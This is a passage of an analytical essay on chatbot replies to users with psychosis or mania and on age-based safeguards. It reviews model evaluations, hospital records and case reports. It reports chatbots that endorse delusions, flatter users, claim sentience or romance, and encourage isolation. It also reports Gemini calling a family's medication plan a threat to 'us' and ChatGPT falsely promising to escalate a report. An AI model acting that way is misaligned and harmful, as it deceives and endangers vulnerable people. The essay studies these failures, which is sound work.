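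The reply also makes it harder to defend stopping protections at 25. In Simon's figures, the yearly rate of first-episode psychosis among people aged 15 to 29 is a little under twice the rate among those aged 30 to 59. If a prompt is worth three minutes a year to a 22-year-old, it would therefore need to be only about twice as effective to be worth the same time to a 40-year-old.

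## The case for the same safeguards at every adult age

If a safeguard is worth having at 22 and only somewhat less useful at 40, a company could give it to every adult. The company would ignore age after 18 and have the assistant respond to what a person writes. This policy has two versions, which differ on privacy but not on how the assistant should behave. In the responsive version, the company would also look for signs of illness in users of any age and do more when they appear. In the privacy-first version, it would keep such monitoring to a minimum, on the grounds that adults are entitled to private conversations and to their own choices.

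Either version would cover people whom a youth setting misses. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. He had a substance-induced manic episode with psychosis, and a chatbot had apparently backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A setting that ended at 25 would not have applied to him.

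What a person writes can also be much more informative than their age. In Simon's figures, the yearly risk of a first episode of psychosis at ages 15 to 29 is only about twice the risk at 30 to 59. If people who have a first episode were 50 times as likely as others to send a certain kind of message, someone who sent it would have about a 4% chance of a first episode that year in the younger group and about a 2% chance in the older one. The figure of 50 is hypothetical, but any sign worth acting on would have to distinguish people who have a first episode from others far better than age does. Either percentage would justify a careful reply but not an alarm.

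### How an assistant should reply to a delusion

Psychiatrists already have a principle for talking to someone with a delusion, which Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call non-collusive empathy in *Lost in Delusion*. The clinician acknowledges that the experience feels real and upsetting, avoids agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. Psychiatrists tend to question the belief cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting them.

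To reply well to the student with the licence plates, the assistant might say that seeing the same pattern everywhere sounds unsettling. It could add that people notice more coincidences when they are short of sleep, and that any busy street will produce some patterns by chance. It would ask how she has been sleeping and whether she has told anyone, but it would not offer to sort her examples.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example in which the user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the user's fear, states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and explains that stress can make normal things feel hostile. It then offers a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and mentions the US crisis line. Most of this follows the clinical principle, but the denial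 is probably blunter than a psychiatrist's response would be. The reply also includes no question about sleep, and it ends by inviting the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

Questions about medication are harder, because a model can give the right advice for a harmful reason. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models an invented conversation with a user called Lee, who believes that reality is a computer simulation. When Lee proposed stopping his mood stabilisers, GPT-4o recommended consulting the prescriber but also offered to log what he experienced without them. Gemini 3 Pro urged him to keep taking them so that he could go on cataloguing glitches in the simulation. That reason holds only while Lee accepts Gemini's account of how the simulation operates. Gemini did much better without the earlier conversation, recommending that the prescriber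 be involved and warning that seeing patterns others miss is often a sign of an approaching crisis.

A good default also helps the user reach other people. Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. GPT-5.2 Instant declined and instead drafted a letter that said that his thoughts had been frightening and that he could no longer carry this alone. Gemini also declined, but told him that his family might try to medicate him and that this "would threaten us".

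The assistant should also be honest about its own abilities. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that he was saving the world. When he wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. A user who believes such a promise may not look for help elsewhere.

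Possible mania calls for a slightly different reply because the user may only be optimistic. If someone writes at four in the morning that they are putting their savings into a new company, the plan alone doesn't show whether they are ill. The assistant could help with a budget, ask how much they have slept this week, and suggest waiting a few days before moving any money. This reply would also be reasonable for a healthy person, so a company could make it the default for everyone.

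### OpenAI's October 2025 update and later results

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the company's approach. OpenAI trained the model to recognise signs of psychosis and mania, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and guide people towards professional care. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks.

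OpenAI evaluated how its updated GPT-5 handled difficult mental health conversations. It estimated that in real use the model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies than the August version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations, 92% of the updated model's replies counted as satisfactory, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.

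The rise from 27% to 92% is probably the least informative of these results. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the older model was almost certain to score low. It also used the same written guides to train the new model and to score it. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, but the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, so no default will satisfy all of them.

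OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. Simulated users tried to draw bad replies out of the model over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, followed OpenAI's mental health policy in 98.1% of its replies. On self-harm it scored 90.1%, significantly worse than the 96.7% of the model it replaced, although OpenAI saw no such decline in experiments with real users. Most real conversations are much easier than these tests.

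In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra handled risky requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI's stricter rules for minors don't list delusions or mania, so its models already seem to be trained to respond to psychotic and bipolar disorders in much the same way by default for users of every age.

The other companies have published less that is relevant here. According to Nicholls and colleagues, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4.5 encouraged delusions and reported a marked improvement over earlier models. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead.

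### Tests by outside researchers

The best-known independent test is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026). Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, and 79 neutral ones of similar length and style. In late August 2025, before the October update, they sent each message in a fresh session to GPT-5 Auto (then the paid default), GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

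Compared with neutral messages, psychotic ones had about 9 times the odds of a worse rating with GPT-5 Auto, 14 times with GPT-4o and 43 times with the free version. These are ratios of odds, so the probabilities differ by less. For example, if 5% of neutral messages received a poor reply, about 32% of psychotic ones would receive one from GPT-5 Auto and about 70% from the free version. Grandiose and disorganised messages received worse replies than delusional ones, which is concerning for mania because grandiose ideas are common in it.

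A single message cannot show what happens after weeks of conversation. To create a long history, a researcher working with Nicholls played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, which increasingly went along with the simulation. In December 2025, the team sent test messages to five models with none of this history, 50 turns of it, and all of it. People scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as validating the delusion, and for safety, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

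| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A long conversation history pulls some models towards agreement but not others. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. But after 50 turns, safety scores had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.96 to 2.79 for Claude. GPT-5.2 quoted earlier statements by Lee, the invented user, back to him as warning signs. These results come from a single invented conversation, and the team collected only one reply to almost every message.

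Results from real conversations are less encouraging. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers took 589 excerpts of about 19 messages each and had newer models reply to each user message. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies for 16 behaviours, and its judgements matched human raters' about 78% of the time.

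One group of behaviours, which includes endorsing a delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies, 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 50.3% of GPT-4o's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Moore and colleagues had selected excerpts with harmful replies, so almost any new reply would look better than the original. Newer and larger models were not better in every respect. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

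Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to conflict with the improvement that Nicholls and colleagues found in the safer models. The difference may arise because Lee's conversation becomes steadily more alarming, whereas a real one may include long stretches of ordinary talk that make the warning signs less prominent.

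To separate the effect of a delusion from that of distress, Aquilina and colleagues had a model play 30 invented people, each distressed in every conversation but delusional in only some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. The weaker models detected distress about as often in both kinds of conversation, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the user was delusional.

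Telling the models to assess distress before replying did not solve this problem. Telling them to assess whether the user was delusional, and to plan the reply accordingly, helped considerably but did not solve it completely. A default safeguard that checks only for distress could therefore miss someone who is calm, cheerful and convinced of a special mission. Good trained behaviour matters most in open models, because anyone can run them without the age settings or alerts that a company might add.

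In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved worse towards users with psychosis or mania than towards those with other conditions, and their behaviour deteriorated faster in these conversations than in those about depression. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is clearly harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02.

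These tests cover models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or the newest models from Anthropic and Google. The good results show that a company can train a model to handle most delusional messages well without a youth setting, but they don't show that every current model handles them well.

### Privacy, free access and the right to choose

A careful reply requires no extra surveillance, because the model has to process the message anyway. The user loses privacy when the company flags the account, shows the conversation to staff or alerts someone else. The privacy-first version would keep the careful replies and drop most of these steps.

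OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* said that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private, though reviewers could still refer imminent threats to other people. OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose someone for the company to alert.

Human review can also reduce users' privacy without helping them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. One worker used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living".

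Supporters of privacy also worry that people will stop confiding in an assistant if they expect it to report them. This is plausible, since many people with early psychosis already hide their symptoms from relatives and doctors. But there is little direct evidence on how alerts change what people tell a chatbot. If the effect is large, alerts could leave a company knowing less about the users it most wants to help. A company could test for this effect by explaining its alert policy to a random half of volunteers and comparing what the two groups disclose.

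The case for free access starts with a shortage of mental health care. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Trials of Woebot and Tess, two earlier mental health chatbots, found short-term reductions in symptoms such as depression and anxiety. But Aquilina and colleagues note that reviews found limited evidence that such chatbots work better than an active comparison treatment. These programs were also much more structured than a general-purpose assistant, and a benefit for depression would not show that long conversations are safe for someone becoming manic.

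Free access helps people less if the free model is worse. In *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), Amandeep Jutla, who worked on the test with Shen, said the only meaningful difference the team found was between the free and paid versions of GPT-5. Poorer people are at higher risk of psychosis and less likely to pay for a subscription. The gap may have narrowed since then. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the model for free users, scored 97.7% on mental health, almost the same as Sol.

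The right to choose is a good reason to let adults decline bedtime reminders, memory limits and alerts, but a weaker reason to let them turn off the model's honesty. An adult's right to believe that strangers are sending messages through licence plates does not oblige a company to provide an assistant that agrees.

The privacy-first version also makes failures harder to find. OpenAI used real conversations to estimate its 65% improvement, and a company that never examined such conversations would have to rely on invented users. Donated transcripts are a partial substitute, as DelusionEval shows, but people who donate them have usually recognised that something went wrong. A company could compromise by having software count bad replies in a random sample of conversations, which would measure how the default performs without showing the conversations to staff or marking anyone's account.

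### A first episode at 19 and a novelist of 50

Good replies may not be enough for a 19-year-old in a first episode. The first signs are often vague, and even the safer models sometimes missed them. When Lee claimed to be an administrator of the simulation, with no earlier conversation for context, GPT-5.2 treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write "a creative manifesto". Even when a model recognises a problem, users can easily ignore a crisis line or a suggestion to take a break, as Platformer points out.

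Asking about sleep imposes so little on users that the company could have the assistant ask everyone as readily as an age-based default would have it ask a 19-year-old. Age would matter more for a step such as alerting a relative, where a false alarm can do real harm. But even if a user's age doubled a very small risk, that would rarely change the decision.

Safeguards that are the same for every adult can also become more cautious as a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a program scored each user's messages for delusional language and adjusted the chatbot's replies to the score. This substantially reduced the escalation of delusional language. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives a reason to assess the whole conversation, since each reply can seem harmless even when the full exchange shows that someone is becoming psychotic.

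The same caution could make an assistant tiresome for a novelist of 50. If her narrator thinks his neighbours are actors, she may send the same sentences as a patient who believes it. The company could exempt fiction, but the assistant could then mistake a delusion for fiction, since people with delusions may sound like characters in a story precisely because they believe what they are saying. In some of its most harmful replies, Grok treated Lee's messages as apparent roleplay in its reasoning and joined in without checking.

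The assistant would do better to ask once whether the text is fiction and then help with it properly. It would ask again only if the writer's own life started to resemble the book, for example if she said that she had stopped sleeping or that her real neighbours were actors too. This would take her a few seconds per project.

It is unclear how close current models come to this, because most of these tests count harmful replies rather than needless interruptions. Weilnhammer and colleagues included healthy simulated users, but measured whether chatbots behaved badly towards them, not whether the chatbots were too cautious. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) covers everyday mental health conversations as well as emergencies, but a novelist asking for edits is not having a mental health conversation. Researchers could test for needless interruptions by giving models pages of first-person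 fiction with paranoid or grandiose narrators, asking for ordinary edits, and counting how often the models suggest seeing a doctor.

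## Whether chatbots bring on or worsen psychosis and mania in young people

All three policies rest on the belief that chatbots can affect the course of psychotic and bipolar disorders, but people can mean four different things by this. A chatbot might cause an illness in someone who would otherwise never have had one. It might bring an illness forward, so that someone who would have had a first episode at 27 has it at 20. It might worsen an episode that has already begun. Or it might only supply the subject of a delusion, as radio and television have done.

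Removing a chatbot that only supplies the subject of a delusion changes what the delusion is about but not the underlying illness. If the chatbot makes the illness start seven years earlier, however, a safeguard that prevents this could let someone finish a degree and start a first job, even if they still become ill later.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous explains a typology that sorts cases by the chatbot's role in the illness. He developed it with a computer scientist and a member of a patient advisory board.

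| Role | What happens | Torous's example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Symptoms begin in someone with no history of psychosis | A person who was unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and shows signs of illness |
| Amplifier | Existing symptoms get worse | A patient who was managing well stays awake all night in a fake romance with a chatbot |
| Co-author | User and chatbot develop a story that pushes the user towards risky action | A British teenager breached Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin |
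| Object | The chatbot becomes the subject of the delusion | Someone developing schizophrenia believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

This list doesn't include making an illness start earlier than it otherwise would. If a chatbot caused a student to fall ill at 20 instead of 27, her case would look just like a catalyst case, because she would have no earlier history of illness either. The roles can also overlap. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may become the object of a delusion and strengthen it in the same conversation.

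Torous, who treats patients with psychosis, is confident that catalyst cases are very rare. After reading the press reports he expected a wave of patients, but it never came. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* goes further and describes the whole phenomenon as familiar illness in a contemporary form, though it accepts that a chatbot can collude with a delusion more easily than a television can.

### The Vanderbilt study

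Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, by contrast, had the impression that they were seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, so they checked the hospital's records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, covering December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to remove accidental matches. This left 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups.

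| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | Delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age (range) | 27.5 (17–66) | 29 (18–81) | 36.5 (18–70) |
| In a first episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Schizophrenia | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The raters then applied Torous's typology to the 28 patients in the left-hand column. They classed 18 as amplifier cases, six as object cases, three as catalyst cases and none as co-author cases. One patient fitted none of the roles. At least 13 of the 17 patients in a first episode must therefore have been amplifier or object cases, in which the raters did not think that the chatbot had started the illness.

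These judgements rely on brief clinical notes, and nobody on the team read the chats. A patient or relative told a clinician about the chatbot, the clinician wrote a sentence or two, and a rater decided from the note whether the chatbot had made things worse.

#### Why 0.013% is not a population risk

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712, but this percentage doesn't measure the chance that a chatbot will make someone psychotic. The 215,712 people were patients, many of whom had probably never used a chatbot, particularly in the first year. Most were presumably in treatment for something other than psychosis, so they could not have counted as cases. If 5,000 of them had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the 28 would be 0.56% of that group. The count also leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots, and anyone who became ill and went to another hospital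 or to none.

Bergson and colleagues say that their figure agrees with OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues put this at about 560,000 people. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure covers only one week and includes people who have been ill for years and whom ChatGPT has not affected. About 1% of people develop a psychotic disorder in their lifetime, so 0.07% in a week would be unsurprising even if chatbots did no harm.

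#### Age or stage of illness

The median age of 27.5 is weak support for a youth setting, because it may only show that patients who use chatbots, or who tell their doctors about it, tend to be young. The patients with neutral chatbot use were almost as young. The significant age difference was with the third group, whose records did not mention chatbot use.

The same pattern could appear if doctors asked younger patients about chatbots more often. Suppose chatbots had worsened psychosis in 10 of every 100 patients at both 22 and 50. If doctors asked half of the younger patients about chatbots and a tenth of the older ones, the notes would show five cases per 100 patients at 22 and one at 50. Nobody knows how large this bias was at Vanderbilt, because the notes don't show which patients doctors didn't ask.

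The large share of first episodes is harder to explain away. The neutral group was about as young, yet only three of its 17 members were in a first episode, which suggests that the stage of the illness matters more than the patient's age. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers a plausible reason in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). People in early psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which chatbots always provide. This explanation would apply to a 45-year-old in a first episode about as well as to a 20-year-old.

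Even this result may partly reflect how clinicians take notes. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, the team asks the family what has changed in recent months, and a chatbot is likely to come up. A patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years has far more appointments on file, any of which could mention harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes. Both differences would make harmful use look more typical of first episodes than it is.

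### The Danish records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard in the Central Denmark Region. They searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings. The notes of 126 patients contained at least one of these words, and in 38 cases both assessors agreed that the chatbot might have done harm. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Fewer than five patients had mania, hypomania or a mixed state.

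The ages in this study don't support the idea that young patients are at special risk. The median age was 27 among all the patients, and 28 both among those whose notes mentioned a chatbot and among the 38 with possible harm. Half of the 38 were between 22 and 39. This is a weak test, because the 38 include people with eating disorders and obsessions as well as psychosis, and the researchers could not publish separate ages for such small groups.

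The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. They say the study does not show causation. Mentions of harmful use rose over the period, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He still thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg".

Clinicians can miss a chatbot's role even when the patient mentions it. Danish psychiatrists have described a man in his twenties who told an emergency department that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, but nobody pursued this at the time. His psychiatrist read the conversations only months after the man had left hospital, once he had told his story to a journalist.

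### Reports from users and families

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them, collected accounts through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians who read the accounts found delusions in 102, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the belief.

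The median age was 35, and half were between 27 and 45. Only 13 people were under 18. A protection that ended at 25 would have missed at least three-quarters of the group. These ages are a poor guide to who is most at risk, because everyone who wrote in had already decided that a chatbot was to blame, and middle-aged people with a spouse may be more likely to have someone to report for them. But they do show that cases people consider serious occur well after the mid-twenties.

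About a third of the 185 people had an earlier mental illness, and 6% had an earlier psychotic disorder. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the accounts, but they often disagreed about this and had no medical records to check. They noted intensive use in 42 accounts, though the form had no question about hours per day. Among the 64 people who said how long they had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months.

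### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 chat messages supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm, or by their families. The study measures use in messages, not hours, and the average was about 20,000 per person. Only four people gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55, so the study provides almost no evidence about young people.

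A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and its labels matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

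The romantic messages may have kept people talking, but it is just as possible that people already attached to the chatbot wrote more of these messages and stayed longer. The study has no comparison group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so sycophancy might be nearly as common in the conversations of heavy users who remain well.

### Whether the illness or the heavy use comes first

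Someone who is becoming manic or psychotic, and is already sleepless or withdrawn from friends, might well spend the night talking to a chatbot. A relative who later found hundreds of messages from the weeks before the crisis could think the chatbot had caused it, even though the heavy use was a symptom of the illness.

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, compares chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. Nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Sarma takes seriously the possibility that chatbots make an episode worse or bring it on earlier, but he thinks they are unlikely to trigger one in somebody with no underlying vulnerability.

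People with early psychosis were looking for answers online before chatbots existed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions. Some of that searching has presumably moved to chatbots, so chatbot use would appear in the histories of new patients even if it had no effect on their illness.

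The survey of young adults that Nagata and colleagues cite fits this explanation as well as the opposite one. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used generative AI, 22% of people who scored high on a psychosis-risk questionnaire used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. High scorers were no more likely to have tried it, and their sessions were not significantly longer. They did use it more for emotional support, which people having frightening experiences might seek.

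Age complicates the question further because, as Nagata and colleagues point out, early symptoms tend to appear in the years of heaviest AI use. At Simon's US rates, a million users aged 15 to 29 would have about 860 first episodes of psychosis a year. If 13% of the users chatted several times a day, as in Buck and Maheux's sample, more than 110 of these episodes would occur in such frequent users, even if chatbots had no effect and ill people used them no more than anyone else. These coincidental cases could produce several true and alarming news stories a month.

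It is hard to tell whether chatbot use or illness came first, because a prodrome can last a year or two. If a student begins chatting through the night in March and becomes convinced of a conspiracy in June, the chatbot use seems to precede the illness, but her friends may remember that she had already stopped answering messages the previous autumn.

Causes can be even harder to establish in individual cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her phone held thousands of messages, going back three months, with a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. She had also gone a week without sleep, and she had a mild fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain.

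### The proposed loop of agreement, isolation and lost sleep

Even if an illness leads someone to use a chatbot, the chatbot could then make the illness worse. Several groups have proposed this kind of loop. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) calls it a delusional feedback loop, driven by the chatbot's repeated agreement. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) adds that chatbots copy a user's way of speaking and build replies from the user's history and ideas, which may make the agreement more convincing.

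A fuller explanation includes isolation and lost sleep. The student with the licence plates gets an encouraging reply at midnight. Her flatmate thinks the idea is nonsense, so the student stops discussing it with her and talks to the assistant instead. She stays up later, the lost sleep makes the pattern seem more significant, and the next night she has more to tell the assistant. Each step is plausible, but some are much better supported by evidence than others.

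Chatbots, particularly older models, often agree with delusions, but it is less clear whether this makes people more certain of them. Shah and Morrin cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, but that research was about ordinary opinions rather than delusions. Augustin and colleagues describe an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which users built on beliefs that the model had validated and rarely used it to check them against reality. This may mean that agreement strengthens delusions, though someone with a firm delusion might do the same with any reply that was not openly hostile.

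**From conviction to isolation and more chatbot use.** Social isolation appears in 57% of the 185 reports, though the figure is probably raised because the relatives' form asked about isolation directly. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. In individual cases, the chatbot sometimes encouraged the withdrawal. ChatGPT, for example, urged the young Danish man to keep his ideas from people who would not understand them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. But withdrawal is among the most common early signs of psychosis, whether or not the person uses a chatbot.

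The claim that long sessions lead to lost sleep has the weakest support. The hospital studies and the chat-log study did not measure sleep, and only 16% of the 185 reports mention losing it. The true share could be much higher, since the relatives' form had no question about sleep. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal as harms that may come before a serious deterioration, which would make them useful warning signs even if they were not causes.

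**From lost sleep to psychosis or mania.** The evidence for this link doesn't involve chatbots, but it is much better, at least for people who already have bipolar disorder. Some of them became manic after doctors kept them awake to treat depression.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the case that comes closest to showing illness follow chatbot use, clear up, and return when the use resumes. A 26-year-old woman slept little for about two nights while talking to GPT-4o, and came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic, later stopped taking it, went back to the chatbot and fell ill again. This pattern is a reason to suspect the chatbot, just as doctors usually suspect a drug when a symptom returns each time a patient takes it. But stopping the antipsychotic,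 taking a prescribed stimulant or being short of sleep again before the relapse could also explain it.

Nothing in the loop depends on age. It might run faster in a 20-year-old who lives alone and has no lectures until noon, but a recently divorced 50-year-old could be in the same position, and no study has compared the two.

### What is known about mania and bipolar disorder

Most of this research concerns delusions, and the figures for mania are small. Seven of Vanderbilt's 28 patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. The study included only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, so it excluded anyone who had mania without psychosis. The Danish records add fewer than five people with mania. OpenAI's 0.07% figure combines psychosis and mania, so it doesn't give a separate rate for mania.

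The leading theory is Østergaard's idea of emotional contagion. A chatbot tends to match its user's tone, so it gives elated, energetic replies to an elated, energetic user, whereas a friend would eventually get tired, change the subject or go to bed.

Shah and Morrin obtained the ChatGPT transcript of their patient in his 30s, who had slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT sensibly advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and suggested ways to promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. Someone in an episode would find that reasoning hard to disprove, because it counts any doubt about their health as evidence that they are well. Shah and Morrin still think the psilocybin, ketamine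 and cocaine he had taken were the more likely cause of the episode.

The Danish man in his twenties is a better candidate for a catalyst case, because he did not use drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently encouraged these beliefs. His psychiatrists diagnosed a single manic episode with psychosis, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time.

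He is convinced that it would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but he was also under severe strain because a close relative was dying and both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses. At his age, a first manic episode can also occur without any family history of mania. His sleep doesn't fit the loop well either. His family thought he was sleeping less than usual, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night. If the watch was accurate, a bedtime reminder would have done little for him, but a reply that questioned the resistance movement might have helped.

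For bipolar disorder, there is a reasonable theory and a handful of striking cases, but no good estimate of how often chatbots worsen mania and no evidence on whether they do so more in 20-year-olds than in 40-year-olds. These cases also don't show whether a chatbot can start bipolar disorder as a lasting illness, since the Danish man may never have another episode.

### Studies that could show cause

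The most direct experiment would give vulnerable people either a flattering chatbot or a sceptical one and compare how many became psychotic, but no ethics committee would allow it. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard asks for more case reports, which would make the pattern clearer but could not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

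Studies that follow people over time would give clearly better evidence. Researchers could recruit several hundred people at clinical high risk of psychosis, collect their chat logs and sleep data with their consent, and assess their symptoms every week or two. If long nights with a chatbot regularly came before symptoms worsened, and rarely came after, it would be less likely that the worsening had led to the chatbot use. Sarma's group at UCSF is already inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs for comparison with what the clinic knows about their mental health. Researchers could still mistake a hidden early symptom for an effect of the chatbot.

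A company could randomly assign a safeguard instead of exposing people to a suspected harm. It would give half of a group of consenting young adults a version of its chatbot that challenges delusions more firmly or suggests stopping at night, then use linked health records to compare how many people in each half had a first episode. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in genes, cannabis use and early symptoms. But at the US rate for ages 15 to 29, a one-year trial would need about 55,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved first episodes, and about 1.7 million in each half to detect one that prevented a tenth of them. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI could find enough participants, although persuading them to link their medical records would be much harder. A trial that measured warning signs, such as poor sleep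 or delusional messages, could be far smaller, but it would not show whether the safeguard prevents illness.

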